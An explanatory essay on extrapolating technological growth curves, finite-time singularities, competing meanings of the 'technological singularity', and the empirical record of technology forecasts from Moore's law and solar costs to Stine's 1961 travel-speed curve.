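# Extrapolating technological trends to infinity, and the technological singularity argument

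## Growth curves, extrapolation and the meanings of "singularity"

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it beyond the data. Planners routinely do this with populations, electricity demand and the price of solar panels, and few people object when the forecast covers a short period. Objections begin when the forecast has no stated end, either because the curve rises forever or because its formula gives an infinite value on a particular date. Critics make the same objection to the technological singularity, a supposed period of technological change so fast, or driven by minds so capable, that ordinary forecasting fails.

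The strength of the objection depends on what a believer in a singularity is claiming. The claim might be that some quantity will become infinite, or only that growth will continue very far beyond today's level, or that AI systems that help build better AI systems will sharply speed up progress. Someone can accept the last claim while thinking the first absurd. Telling the three apart takes about a first course in calculus.

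### What goes into an extrapolation

An extrapolation needs a measure, a curve fitted to it, a range of data and a forecast horizon, which is how far the forecast extends past the last data point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of his measure, computer hardware performance. The data covered a few decades, and the horizon ran from 12 to 37 years.

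He also needed a target, the computing power required to match a brain, because he was using a measure of machines to make a forecast about minds. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assume, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles roughly every two years, the first gap closes in about 20 years and the second in about 66.

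Whether progress is exponential also depends on the measure chosen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the example of chess programs. Their Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, has risen in roughly a straight line. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, on which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially.

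### Four growth curves

In this section, A is the quantity, t is time and dA/dt is the rate at which A grows. Most arguments about technological trends use one of four curves.

- Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time: dA/dt = k, so A = A₀ + kt, where A₀ is the starting level and k a constant.
- Exponential growth is proportional to the level already reached: dA/dt = kA, so A = A₀e^(kt). Its doubling time is constant, at 0.69/k.
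- Hyperbolic growth follows one over the time left before some date t*. Its simplest equation is dA/dt = kA², which gives A = 1/(k(t* − t)).
- Logistic growth starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling K: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, so A = K/(1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−kt)). People also call it an S-curve.

The table starts all four at 1, with k = 1 and a ceiling of 100 for the logistic curve.

| t | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
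|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.39 | – | 6.95 |
| 5 | 6 | 148 | – | 60 |
| 10 | 11 | 22,026 | – | 99.6 |

The exponential column gets large, but every entry is finite, and would be at any later date too. People often use "exponential" loosely for growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, which no exponential does.

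The logistic equation is the exponential equation minus a term that slows growth. This term removes one per cent of the growth at a level of 1, half at 50, and all of it at 100. The two columns differ by less than two per cent until t = 1, so early data are a poor guide to which curve a trend is following.

### When a formula reaches infinity

The equation dA/dt = kA^r covers linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth. The speed of improvement is proportional to the current level, A, raised to the power r, which is called the returns exponent. Growth is linear at r = 0, proportional to the square of time at r = ½, and exponential at r = 1. For any r above 1, the formula gives an infinite value at a finite date. At r = 2 the curve is the plain hyperbola in the table, and at other values above 1 it is proportional to one over some power of the time left before that date.

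Suppose A = 1 at t = 0. If dA/dt = A, growth is exponential and A always takes 0.69 units of time to double. If dA/dt = A², the first doubling takes 0.5 units, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. These times add up to 1, so A doubles infinitely many times before the blow-up date, t = 1. It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, when the exponential is still below 3. Mathematicians call this property of a formula a finite-time singularity. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 population formula is a famous case of one fitted to real data.

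Quite modest assumptions can produce a finite-time singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, describes a model of long-run growth that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. In the model, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population multiplied by the existing level of technology, since more people have more ideas and new ideas build on old ones. Population grows to whatever size the technology can feed. Technology therefore speeds up its own growth both directly and by increasing the population, and the solution goes to infinity at a finite date.

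There is a general test for a growth law of any shape, dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA, made at speed f(A), takes a time dA/f(A). Add up these times from the starting level all the way to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The formula reaches infinity at t* if the integral is finite. Otherwise A stays finite at every date, however fast it grows. The test requires f(A) to be positive at every value of A above the start. The logistic curve doesn't meet this condition, because f(A) falls to zero at the ceiling and A never exceeds it. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1. With f(A) = A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which has no upper bound, so exponential growth doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

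Ord points out an intermediate case, f(A) = A log A. Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so the doubling time keeps shrinking and growth is super-exponential. Yet the integral of 1/f(A) is log(log A), which also grows without bound, though extremely slowly. Starting from 2, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, and the nth takes about 1/n. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite. The solution is A = 2^(e^t), which is about 7 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3 and 27 quadrillion at t = 4, but never becomes infinite. If the logarithm is squared, so that f(A) = A(log A)², the integral converges and A becomes infinite at t = 1.44.

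Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whom most readers associate with the singularity, argued for the A log A law in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. His argument, which Sandberg quotes at length, was based on networks. If a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, its total value is the number of users times that logarithm. Kurzweil also preferred a law without a blow-up date partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

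Data usually cannot show which side of the line a process lies on if it is close to the line. Three processes that start at 1 with k = 1, and have r = 0.999, 1 and 1.001, reach about 21,000, 22,000 and 23,000 after ten units of time, or some fourteen doublings. Only the third has a blow-up date, at t = 1,000, but real measures of technology are far too noisy to separate the three. Ord adds a more basic difficulty. The integral runs to infinity, and deficient growth over one stretch can be offset over another, so no finite run of data can establish or exclude a finite-time singularity unless the forecaster assumes the form of the equation beforehand. A rising growth rate is evidence of super-exponential growth over the run observed, but weak evidence of anything stronger.

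The equation also treats feedback as continuous, but each round of a real feedback loop takes some time, called the generation time. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

An infinite value can be harmless. Suppose a system's success rate rises in a straight line from zero at t = 0 to 100 per cent at t = 1, and someone measures its reliability by the average number of tasks per failure. That number is 2 at a 50 per cent success rate, 10 at 90 per cent, 100 at 99 per cent and infinite at 100 per cent, as in the hyperbolic column above. The infinite value means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord borrows the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from how someone measures a thing. Changing the scale does not always remove such an infinity. Taking logarithms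 never does, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity on the same date.

Some economists reject formulas that give a blow-up date for a quantity that cannot plausibly be infinite. Sandberg quotes a paper on the growth of knowledge that sets two conditions: knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, and it must not have started from zero at a finite date in the past. Under the growth law above, any r greater than 1 violates the first condition and any r less than 1 violates the second, which leaves only exponential growth (r = 1).

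Sandberg thinks this is too strict a standard for a model, because it assumes that the equation must hold for all time. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but astronomers still use it to predict orbits. Similarly, a hyperbola could describe growth well over many doublings and fail before the blow-up date. Ord takes this view of recent models of AI progress and is not sure that anyone working on them expects a real quantity to become infinite.

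That seems right as a defence of the models, but once the modeller concedes that the equation fails before t*, the blow-up date is no longer a forecast. It is only a time by which some other process must have taken over. The modeller still has to say how far up the curve that happens, because the formula is the same whether the hyperbola fails at 10 or at a billion.

### What people mean by "the singularity"

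The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. His account of the conversation gives no equation or date and does not mention thinking machines.

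In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a chapter that later writers usually date to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vinge joined this idea to that of a singularity. He considered superhuman intelligence the essential element, and called its arrival a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". Kurzweil brought the word to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the date at 2045 and based much of its case on long-run curves.

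By the time Sandberg surveyed the literature he could list nine senses of the term. Four of them matter most for a debate about extrapolation:

- Accelerating change: technology, and with it the economy and society, grows exponentially or faster. Sandberg places Kurzweil here.
- A limit to prediction: change becomes so rapid, or the minds behind it so superior, that people today cannot foresee what follows. This is Vinge's emphasis.
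- An intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves or their successors in a strong feedback loop, as in Good's argument.
- Infinite progress: the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time.

Sandberg says that few people, if any, consider the last sense plausible. The one possible exception he can think of is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the final state of a collapsing universe, which has little to do with technology forecasts. He also complains that the word "singularity" has misled many people into assuming that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, so they dismiss it as unphysical.

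In another sense on the list, used by the forecaster Theodore Modis, the singularity is the midpoint of a logistic curve, after which growth begins to slow. This is close to the reverse of what Kurzweil means. Another of Sandberg's models, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has no acceleration. Human ability stays fixed while machine ability rises in a straight line from far below. People notice little while the machines are well beneath them, but the line then crosses the narrow band of human ability and keeps going. This is a singularity in the sense that superhuman intelligence arrives, and the growth in the first column of the table would be enough to produce it.

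Philosophers who defend the idea of a singularity tend to define it without growth curves. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to Good and describes generations of machines, each creating more intelligent ones. Chalmers (2012), replying to his critics in *The singularity*, calls a singularity "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", where superintelligence means intelligence far above the human level. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. These last two definitions are vague about how fast and how far intelligence must increase, but neither requires it to become infinite.

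Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, tried to reduce the confusion after some years of collecting arguments from both camps. He concluded that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and that the word appears to come from black holes, where physical quantities lose their meaning, and not from mathematics. This describes most writers since Vinge reasonably well but fits the first recorded use badly. Vinge himself remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, with no superhuman minds. "Essential singularity" is also a standard term in the theory of complex functions, which von Neumann and Ulam, as mathematicians, would have known. It means a point near which a function has no limit, not even an infinite one. A point where a function goes to infinity is called a pole. It is impossible to say whether Ulam intended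 anything so exact, but the technical meaning is closer to a breakdown of prediction than to infinite growth.

### Two arguments for a singularity

Two quite different arguments lead to the conclusion that something of this kind will happen. The first reasons from the historical trend:

1. Over a long record, measures of technological progress have grown exponentially or faster.
2. The cause is a lasting feedback. Each stage of technology supplies the methods for building the next, and success attracts more resources.
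3. When one method exhausts its potential another replaces it, so the levelling off of single technologies does not stop the growth of the whole.
4. Nothing will break this pattern before technology has gone far beyond its present level.
5. Therefore technological change will become too fast for ordinary forecasting.

Premises 2 and 3 come from what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. Sandberg reconstructs the mathematical form Kurzweil gave it. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, which alone makes its growth exponential. Kurzweil then multiplies that rate by the resources available for computation, which he assumes grow exponentially and independently. The result is double exponential growth, in effect the A log A law again.

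Sandberg asks why resources should grow at a steady rate regardless of knowledge. Greater knowledge ought to make the economy richer and pay for more computers. With this feedback included, the equations have a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's curve stays finite only because he left out the feedback, which his own second premise would lead a reader to expect.

The other argument reasons from AI that improves AI:

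1. People will build AI systems as good as human researchers at designing AI systems.
2. Those systems will design successors more capable than themselves.
3. The successors will be better designers in turn, and the gains will not shrink so fast from round to round that the process stalls.
4. No obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, slow experiments or a decision to stop, will halt it early.
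5. Therefore AI capability will rise rapidly to a level far above the human one.

None of these premises relies on a historical growth curve. Premise 3 is about returns, and it does not require r to be above 1, because growth with r at 1 or somewhat below it can still go very far if the constant k is large. The conclusion does not involve infinity either. Showing that some long-run trend was badly measured, or bound to level off, therefore does not affect most of this argument. Sandberg similarly says that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, so its defenders cannot use the curves as evidence either.

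In practice writers mix the two. Vinge took his date from the hardware trend and the idea of runaway growth from Good's feedback argument. He wrote that if the singularity failed to happen, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex design work needed to keep it rising, and the world would be left with very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". Chalmers makes a much weaker claim, that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless certain specific conditions prevent it. A break in the hardware trend would count heavily against Vinge's thirty-year forecast, but Chalmers could accept it and keep his conclusion because his timescale is so much longer.

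## What justifies a trend forecast and how far ahead such forecasts have held

The argument for a singularity from historical trends treats past growth as evidence about future growth. One objection in principle is that past measurements never determine a single curve. Suppose a technology scores 1, 2 and 4 at t = 0, 1 and 2. The exponential 2^t passes through all three points, but so does the quadratic 1 + t/2 + t²/2. At t = 3 they give 8 and 7, but at t = 10 they give 1,024 and 56. Infinitely many other curves also fit, because t(t − 1)(t − 2) is zero at all three points and a forecaster can add any multiple of it to either curve. Subtracting it from the quadratic lowers the forecast at t = 3 from 7 to 1. More data rule out particular curves, but a forecaster can construct a similar term for any finite number of points.

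The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought all of science was in this position. According to an early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a potentially infinite number of theories will fit any set of observations, and that scientists make progress by testing theories and rejecting those that fail. He was much less hopeful about forecasts that extend a trend.

### Trends and laws

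In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws of development that people can use to predict its future course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought this belief confused trends with laws, and he gave technical progress as an example of a trend. A law states what will happen whenever certain conditions hold, so it supports "if X, then Y" predictions. A trend is only a fact about what happened in a particular place and period. It can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it cannot by itself support an unconditional prediction.

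Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about, but he complained that people forget the conditions trends depend on. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of Marx's trend towards an ever greater accumulation of means of production, which one would hardly expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper wanted forecasters to keep trying to imagine conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear. But no one can be sure of having thought of all the conditions, and Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argued that this makes trend forecasts unreliable.

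Popper also argued more broadly that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can predict by scientific means what people will only discover later. This argument rules out predicting specific discoveries, but not all technology forecasting. Someone who expects solar panels to be about 10 per cent cheaper next year need not know which improvement in manufacturing will lower the price, much as a life insurer need not know which customers will die. Popper himself accepted some social predictions. In a preface quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allowed that economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

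The point about trends and conditions is harder to answer. The usual reply is that a method's good record is evidence even when nobody understands well why the method works. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from recorded cycles many centuries before anyone had a law of gravity. Popper answered that eclipses are a special case because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated and repeats itself.

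People can check whether the cost of a technology behaves regularly enough to forecast, though, and Popper's own reasoning suggests how. He held that science must test a supposed law on new instances, and that history as a whole offers none because it happens only once. Watching one caterpillar carefully, he wrote, will not help anyone foresee the butterfly. This is a serious problem for a forecast about technological progress as a whole, but much less of a problem for one about the price of memory chips or polystyrene, because there have been dozens of such products and each is a new instance.

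### Testing the method on past data

The check is called a hindcast. The researcher picks a date in the past, fits a curve using only the data available up to that date, extends it, and compares the result with what happened next. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas for the cost of a unit after inflation. Three of them were simple:

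- Moore's law, in a generalised form: cost falls by a constant percentage every year.
- Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936: cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.
- Goddard's law: cost depends on how much manufacturers produce in a given year, so that progress comes purely from economies of scale.

The other three were variations or combinations. One, which joined Moore's law to Wright's, fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. A curve that fits past data well can still forecast badly, because an extra parameter lets it follow chance variations in that data and project them into the future.

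Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, but the choice of formula made little difference. Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Nagy and colleagues explained the near tie with an idea from the researcher Devendra Sahal. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If production grows exponentially, x is proportional to e^(gt), so cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of wg. For instance, if w is 0.5 and g is 0.2 a year, cost falls by about 10 per cent a year and by 29 per cent with every doubling of cumulative production. A forecaster cannot tell from such data whether the fall in cost depends on time or on production. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases.

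If production stopped growing, cost would keep falling at the old rate under Moore's law but more and more slowly under Wright's. Technologies whose production fell significantly were rare in the data, so the hindcasts are a weak test of this difference. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) later found, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and that when one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. The record therefore supports both sides of the argument with Popper, since the trend forecasts had predictive value but the people making them did not know which conditions the trends depended on.

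Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They used only Moore's law, modeled as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If an unexpected shortage raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price instead of returning to the old line.

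They applied the model to 53 technologies, estimating the average yearly change from only the five most recent changes and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the outcomes. They chose such a short record to get as many test forecasts as possible out of short series.

The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the model predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. They proposed that this was because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go the same way, and a version of the model that allowed for this matched the errors well. Accuracy also improved as they lengthened the record from 4 years to 16, as expected if the trends were fairly stable. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

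They found that at long horizons technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, which is awkward for anyone forecasting rapid progress. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias could have been due to chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence that it was real, although few series were long enough to test it.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond's basic error formula is short. Let K² be the variance of the yearly shocks to the logarithm of cost. For a forecast h years ahead from m yearly changes, the variance of the error, in units of K², is

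h + h²/m

The h term comes from future shocks, since each year adds one unit of variance. The h²/m term comes from not knowing the true slope of the trend. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of 1/m, and an error in the slope grows by a factor of h over h years, which multiplies its variance by h². Farmer and Lafond also multiply the whole expression by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster estimates K from the same data. With 20 years of data this factor adds only 12 per cent, so the table leaves it out.

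The table takes m = 20 and sets K at 0.15, their estimate for solar modules. The last two columns give the factor by which the real price might be above or below the forecast, with about 95 per cent confidence. One uses the basic formula, and the other doubles the variance, in line with the errors they observed.

| Years ahead (h) | Variance (h + h²/m) | Standard deviation | Margin, basic formula | Margin, doubled variance |
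|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 40 | 6.3 | 6.7 times | 15 times |
| 100 | 600 | 24.5 | 1,550 times | 33,000 times |

On the basic formula, a five-year forecast of one dollar means a price between about 50 cents and two dollars, which is good enough for many plans. A 20-year forecast is a rough guide, and a 100-year forecast of one dollar would cover everything from less than a tenth of a cent to more than a thousand dollars. Solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10 per cent a year, which over a century would reduce the price by a factor of about 22,000. With the doubled variance, the margin of error is larger than the entire predicted change, so the forecaster could not be confident that the price would fall at all.

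The two parts of the formula are equal when h = m. So when a forecast extends over a longer period than the record covers, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the slope, and this part grows with the square of the horizon. The length of the record is therefore a sensible limit for a forecast based only on the trend. The variance grows without limit as h increases, so an extrapolation with no stated end has no finite margin of error, and the range of likely values eventually includes almost any outcome.

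With the figures above and K treated as known, the median forecast for solar modules falls forever, but the mean forecast stops falling after about 79 years and then rises without limit. The mean rises because there is a small chance that the estimated slope is badly wrong, and at long horizons the prices implied by that chance are high enough to dominate the average. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median, and they note that the expected cost goes to infinity as the horizon does. This infinity comes from extending a model with an uncertain slope too far into the future, so it shouldn't be taken as a prediction about solar panels.

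Even the figure of 600 for a century is optimistic. The formula assumes that the average rate of improvement and the size of the shocks never change, and it sets no lower limit on cost. The changing conditions Popper described would add to the error. The main tests also covered forecasts only up to 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond obtained similar results when they included every available forecast, up to 73 years ahead, but very few technologies have records that long.

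These hindcasts also provide little evidence about curves that reach infinity at a finite date. They tested forecasts of costs falling at a steady percentage rate, and their record does not carry over to growth whose percentage rate keeps rising.

### Trends that broke and limits that did not hold

Moore's law began as a ten-year forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled roughly every year since 1959, to about 64. He extended the trend to 1975, which gave 65,000 components. The most complex chips of 1975 came close to that number. That year Moore said the pace would slow to a doubling every two years.

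He was wise to change it, because annual doubling from 1975 would have put about nine billion billion components on a chip by 2022. Nvidia's H100, a large processor introduced that year, has 80 billion, so that forecast would have been about a hundred million times too high. Doubling every two years was far more accurate. Starting from the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, it gives 109 billion in 2022.

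Part of that success comes from counting transistors per chip, because the H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 1971 chip. Transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.7 years. The industry also used Moore's law as a target and spent heavily to meet it, so the forecast helped keep the trend going. Still, it is hard to find another technology forecast that came so close after half a century.

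Clock speed in the same chips, by contrast, departed from its trend after 26 years. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a doubling about every 2.7 years. Another 20 years at that rate would have brought clock speed above 600 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached about 6 gigahertz.

Engineers can explain the break quite well. As transistors shrank, designers had lowered the voltage, which let chips switch faster without producing too much heat. By about 2005 the transistors leaked so much current that the voltage could not go much lower. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them for more processor cores and larger memories. This is close to a textbook case of what Popper meant, since the trend depended on falling voltage and ended when the voltage could no longer fall much. Someone who understood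 the physics could have seen the danger, but the previous 26 years of the trend gave no sign of it.

Forecasters also err in the other direction, by predicting limits that don't appear. The web page *Conservatives* quotes F. H. Clauser's 1967 report for the US National Academy of Sciences. Clauser said that whenever people compared old forecasts of aircraft, engines and radar with what happened, they found that "engineers and scientists are a conservative lot in their predictions". The problems in front of them looked so hard that they imagined a natural barrier ahead, where progress would level off.

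The history of chips supports Clauser to some extent. Around 1980 many engineers expected that light could not print features much smaller than a micrometre, but the industry has since used it to print features less than a tenth of that size. People have announced the end of Moore's law so often since then that the announcements became an industry joke. But Clauser's timing was unlucky, because aircraft speed came first on his list, and the record for a crewed powered aircraft, which the X-15 rocket plane set in October 1967, still stands.

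Solar power offers better evidence of excessive caution, because the forecasts have been collected. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6 per cent a year, and all were below 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, that amounts to a fall of four fifths, compared with less than a quarter under the average projection. Almost any simple extrapolation of the historical trend would have been more accurate than the models behind these projections.

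Experts can also be too hopeful. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They suggest bias, herding and vested interests as reasons to distrust expert opinion, though they would still use it alongside statistical forecasts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) later compared the two approaches for several energy technologies and found that the statistical models did better overall, although nearly all forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. So the slight optimism that Farmer and Lafond found at long horizons does not hold for every group of technologies or every period.

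Forecasts of how widely a technology will be used are less reliable than forecasts of its cost. Farmer and Lafond assumed that solar energy would keep growing exponentially, which gave it 20 per cent of all energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels would supply 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 per cent of electricity and a much smaller share of all energy. The extrapolation was far too high, and the agency's figure now looks much too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and that they had no good estimates of the error.

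Forecasters using this method have since become more careful about uncertainty, but they don't forecast much further ahead. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of such work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking and lists an unfinished study of how predictable the spread of technologies is. The researchers typically publish a range of outcomes with probabilities, where older forecasters drew a single line. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The extra ten years widened the error from a factor of two to a factor of about five.

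### Counting the failures

Examples like clock speed show that a trend can break, but we can't use them to estimate how often trends do, because the best-known forecasts are often known for having failed. The extrapolations of travel speed and world population that critics like to cite are famous for this reason. Suppose a critic can name ten spectacular failures. If forecasters made 20 comparable forecasts, at least half failed. If they made 2,000, the failure rate may have been as low as one in 200. The critic's list would be the same in both cases, because people rarely talk about forecasts that turned out roughly right, such as an accurate forecast of electricity demand.

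Selection bias also affects the favourable examples. Moore's law is famous because it lasted. Many engineers may have made similar forecasts in 1965 for products that stopped improving in 1970, and those forecasts would probably have been forgotten. Estimating a failure rate requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener provided such a set in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts the book among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Its fame means that it may not be typical of forecasting in general, but Kahn and Wiener fixed their list long before anyone could score it.

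*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that judges rated fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts as good and timely. That is a poor result for forecasts they had called "very likely", which most readers would take to mean a chance of at least 80 per cent. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found wide differences. About 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct, so the other fields together must have done worse than the overall rate.

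Having a steady trend to follow may well be part of why forecasts worked in computing, but the evidence is thin. A hundred forecasts in nine fields is an average of 11 per field, so judging two or three differently could change a field's score a good deal. Kahn and Wiener were also predicting whether particular innovations would arrive, and such a prediction can fail even if the underlying measure of performance follows its trend exactly. In addition, no one could be sure in advance that computing would be the field whose trend lasted.

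The hindcasts don't rely on judges or reputations, because the researchers make every forecast the data allow and count them all. But the choice of technologies creates a selection problem. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, and a product that failed early is less likely to have ten years of price and production data. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol, because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster in the past would not have had the full record, and might have extended a promising early trend in one of the 13.

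The mix of products also matters. Of the 53 remaining technologies, 39 were chemicals or metals that the study classed with them. Much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, so those series end just before the 1973 oil shock sharply raised the price of the industry's main raw material. The measured errors therefore come from technologies the researchers already knew were improving, and many of the records miss a change in conditions that would have tested the forecasts much more severely.

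## Two forecasts carried to infinity: travel speed and world population

A hindcast can show how a method does over 10 or 20 years, but not what happens to a forecast carried to infinity. Two such forecasts, published within seven months of each other in 1960 and 1961, gave dates that have now passed: 1982 for near-infinite travel speed and November 2026 for an infinite human population.

### From running to orbit

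In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, a shortened version of a May 1961 essay, the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine explained how to draw what he called a trend curve by plotting the highest speed people have reached against the date. The table uses Stine's points, ending with the crewed orbit he expected in 1961. The last column gives the average doubling time for speed since the row above.

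| Date | Fastest way to travel | Speed (mph) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | Running | 10 | – |
| 2000 BC | Horse | 30 | 18,000 years |
| 1800 | Ship | 40 | 9,000 years |
| 1905 | Train | 128 | 63 years |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 | 17 years |
| 1952 | Aeroplane at Mach 2 | about 1,300 | 10 years |
| 1961 | Spacecraft in orbit | 17,500 | 2.4 years |

Some of these data points are doubtful. The fastest clippers of the 1850s reached only about 25 mph, and railway historians doubt the 128 mph that the Pennsylvania Railroad claimed for its train. But no plausible correction would remove the acceleration, so speeds did grow super-exponentially over this period.

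Stine demonstrated this with graph paper. On ordinary axes, the curve looked flat until recent times and then shot up. On a logarithmic speed scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, it still bent upwards. It bent upwards even when he also put time on a reversed logarithmic scale, which spaces dates by the time left before a chosen end date. On such a plot, a hyperbola is straight if the end date is the date when it goes to infinity, and bends upwards if the end date is later. The bend may therefore only reflect Stine's choice of end date.

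He concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", or possibly sooner, but admitted that he had no idea how. Because no known engine could reach such speeds, he inferred that a major scientific breakthrough was probably only a few years away. He urged science fiction writers to consider how a new space drive would affect rocket programmes and world politics.

This inference is the weakest part of the essay. Stine had noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle levels off, and that the overall curve keeps rising because new kinds replace old ones. Forecasters call this pattern an envelope curve. The points on his graph represent machines that people had already invented. They are some evidence that people will invent more, but very little evidence of when the next one will arrive or how fast it will go.

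### The forecast of 1953

Stine's readers had a reason to take the curve seriously. According to him, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew it in 1953 to convince people that space flight was coming, and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957 and escape velocity shortly afterwards. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957 and sent Luna 1 past the Moon in January 1959.

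Independent confirmation is hard to find. Stine worked closely with Colonel William Davis, a former chief of the same office, so he was well placed to hear the story, but he told it after the event and in praise of the method. Kevin Kelly repeats it on his blog, The Technium, citing Damien Broderick's 1990s book *The Spike*. A memo or graph dated before Sputnik would be stronger evidence than both accounts together.

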